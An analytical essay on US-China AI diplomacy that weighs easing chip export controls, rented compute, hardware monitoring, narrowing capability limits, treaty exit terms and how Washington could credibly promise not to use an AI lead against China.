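Easing chip controls would give China something it can use immediately. It would also reduce the advantage that makes a ceiling tolerable for the United States, so Washington would want to control how far the controls are eased.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, which would hold the American advantage at a fixed level instead of maximising it. A looser rule from January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. By AI Frontiers' estimate, this could still mean 2 million chips. If all new chips were split two to one between the United States and China, a starting ratio of 9 to 1 would fall to 15 to 4, or less than four to one, after the United States had added 6 units and China 3. The ratio would actually fall less than this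 because Nvidia sells many better chips than the H200 to American customers.

Washington has already given away some of the chip access it could offer China in a treaty. When Trump decided to allow H200 sales in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he didn't seem to have received anything from China in return, and that he had won a trade truce weeks earlier without offering chips. By May 2026, ten of China's largest technology companies had permission to buy H200s, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. The November rule gave Washington a new restriction it could offer to relax, but Chinese negotiators have learned that they can get chips by waiting, without conceding anything.

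Beijing may also want different goods. The Carnegie Endowment expected it to make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign chips fill the gaps. Memory chips or manufacturing equipment would help China build its own industry, so Beijing would probably accept less of them in exchange. The United States would also give up more by supplying them, because a factory keeps producing chips after a treaty collapses.

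The credibility of an American promise to supply chips depends on whether China buys them or rents them. Chips delivered to China stay there, so Beijing can rely on them, but Washington loses its leverage once they arrive. Under the looser policy that Rhodium Group examines, Chinese companies would instead rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Renting makes the treaty easier to enforce because Washington could cut off a country that broke it, but a government that wants self-reliance will hesitate to depend on rented compute.

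Chips with built-in monitoring might be a compromise. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that could control which other chips an AI chip connects to and log its activity. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. China would own the hardware, and inspectors could confirm that nobody was using it for a forbidden training run. Beijing would have to trust that American engineers hadn't hidden anything else in the processor, so Chinese engineers would need to help design it.

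### Limits that start unequal

A treaty could begin as a freeze and turn into a ceiling. In the earlier example, the best American models score 100 and the best Chinese ones 94. Suppose that the treaty holds American developers at 100 and lets the Chinese limit rise by two points a year, so that the countries are level after three years. The size of the gap multiplied by how long it lasts gives a rough measure of the advantage that the United States keeps:

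| Treaty | Gap over three years | Advantage in point-years |
|---|---|---:|
| Freeze | Stays at 6 | 18 |
| Narrowing limits | Falls steadily from 6 to 0 | 9 |
| Ceiling at 100 | Falls steadily from 6 to 0 in the first year | 3 |

Narrowing limits are roughly halfway between the freeze the leader prefers and the ceiling the follower prefers. They also give the leader time to work on safety while it is still ahead. Compared with a simple ceiling, China would have to give up two years of parity and believe that the later steps will happen.

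That belief is the weak point, because the United States gets its advantage first and has less to lose by leaving as the gap closes. The Montreal Protocol had a similar problem in reverse, since developing countries got their delay before they had to give up CFCs. Its fund gave them a continuing reason to comply. An AI treaty could give the United States one by linking each narrowing step to something China provides, such as wider inspections. The steps should also happen automatically on fixed dates, because if each one needed a new American decision, any election could stop the process.

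Finke considers other ways to relax a limit, such as raising it once experts agree that the danger has fallen. This would track safety better than a fixed date, but the two governments might never agree that the experts were right, and a delay would favour whichever country was ahead. None of the eight treaties or treaty systems he surveys, including the Washington treaty, sets out conditions under which it would end entirely. They mainly deal with what happens when a country wants to leave.

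Exit terms matter more as the limits converge. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods, and Japan gave two years' notice in 1934. While the United States is well ahead, four months is enough time for it to react if China leaves. Once the two countries are level, neither has a lead to fall back on, so the treaty could lengthen the notice period each year as the gap narrows.

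Inspectors could not measure capability nearly as precisely as the scores of 94 and 100 imply. A real schedule would probably use chips or training compute, which track capability only loosely. Wagman would replace the speed limit with warning signs agreed in advance, such as AI doing much more of the research or a sudden rise in computing power. When they appeared, specified work would have to slow or stop. Neither country would lose anything until then, which makes such a deal easier to sign. But the leader would expect to reach the warning signs first, so the two countries would still argue about unequal losses when deciding where to set them.

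### Promising not to use a lead

China would mind second place less if it could be sure that the leading country wouldn't use its power to destroy China. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to threaten a rival's survival. They worry that a rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, even if AI that powerful turned out to be impossible. Giving up the option of trampling would make a very damaging war less likely, and the United States would lose little if it never intended to use it.

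A promise alone is easy to break, so governments try to attach consequences to breaking it. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and then face criticism for breaking that promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited, and a country with overwhelming power could ignore other governments.

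A loss that looks large today may seem trivial to a government that controls much more powerful AI. Leaders can also change their minds once domination becomes possible. They can also be replaced, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

Stronger measures would make violating another country's sovereignty difficult, not just embarrassing. Patell and Guest list writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behavior, and using hardware to prevent some capabilities altogether. Scher and Thiergart suggest building models that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for present systems after a few years of research but may be extremely hard for more capable ones. China would also need to confirm that the American military was using the restricted version of a model.

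The promise doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give one country such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If American measures halved the last of these chances, the combined risk would fall to about 6 percent. That could be enough to prevent an attack even if Beijing still distrusted Washington. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

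The effect of an American promise of restraint depends on whether China must sign the treaty to benefit from it. In the example where finishing second is worth 40 to China, suppose that American restraint raises this to 50. If China gets the benefit only by signing, a freeze is worth 50 and a race with a 10 percent chance of winning is still worth 46, so China signs. If the United States promises restraint whether or not China signs, the race becomes worth 55 and China refuses the freeze, as it did before. But a promise that applies only to countries that sign is also a threat to those that don't, so it does little to reassure them. Washington would do better to promise restraint towards every country and offer something else in exchange for a freeze.
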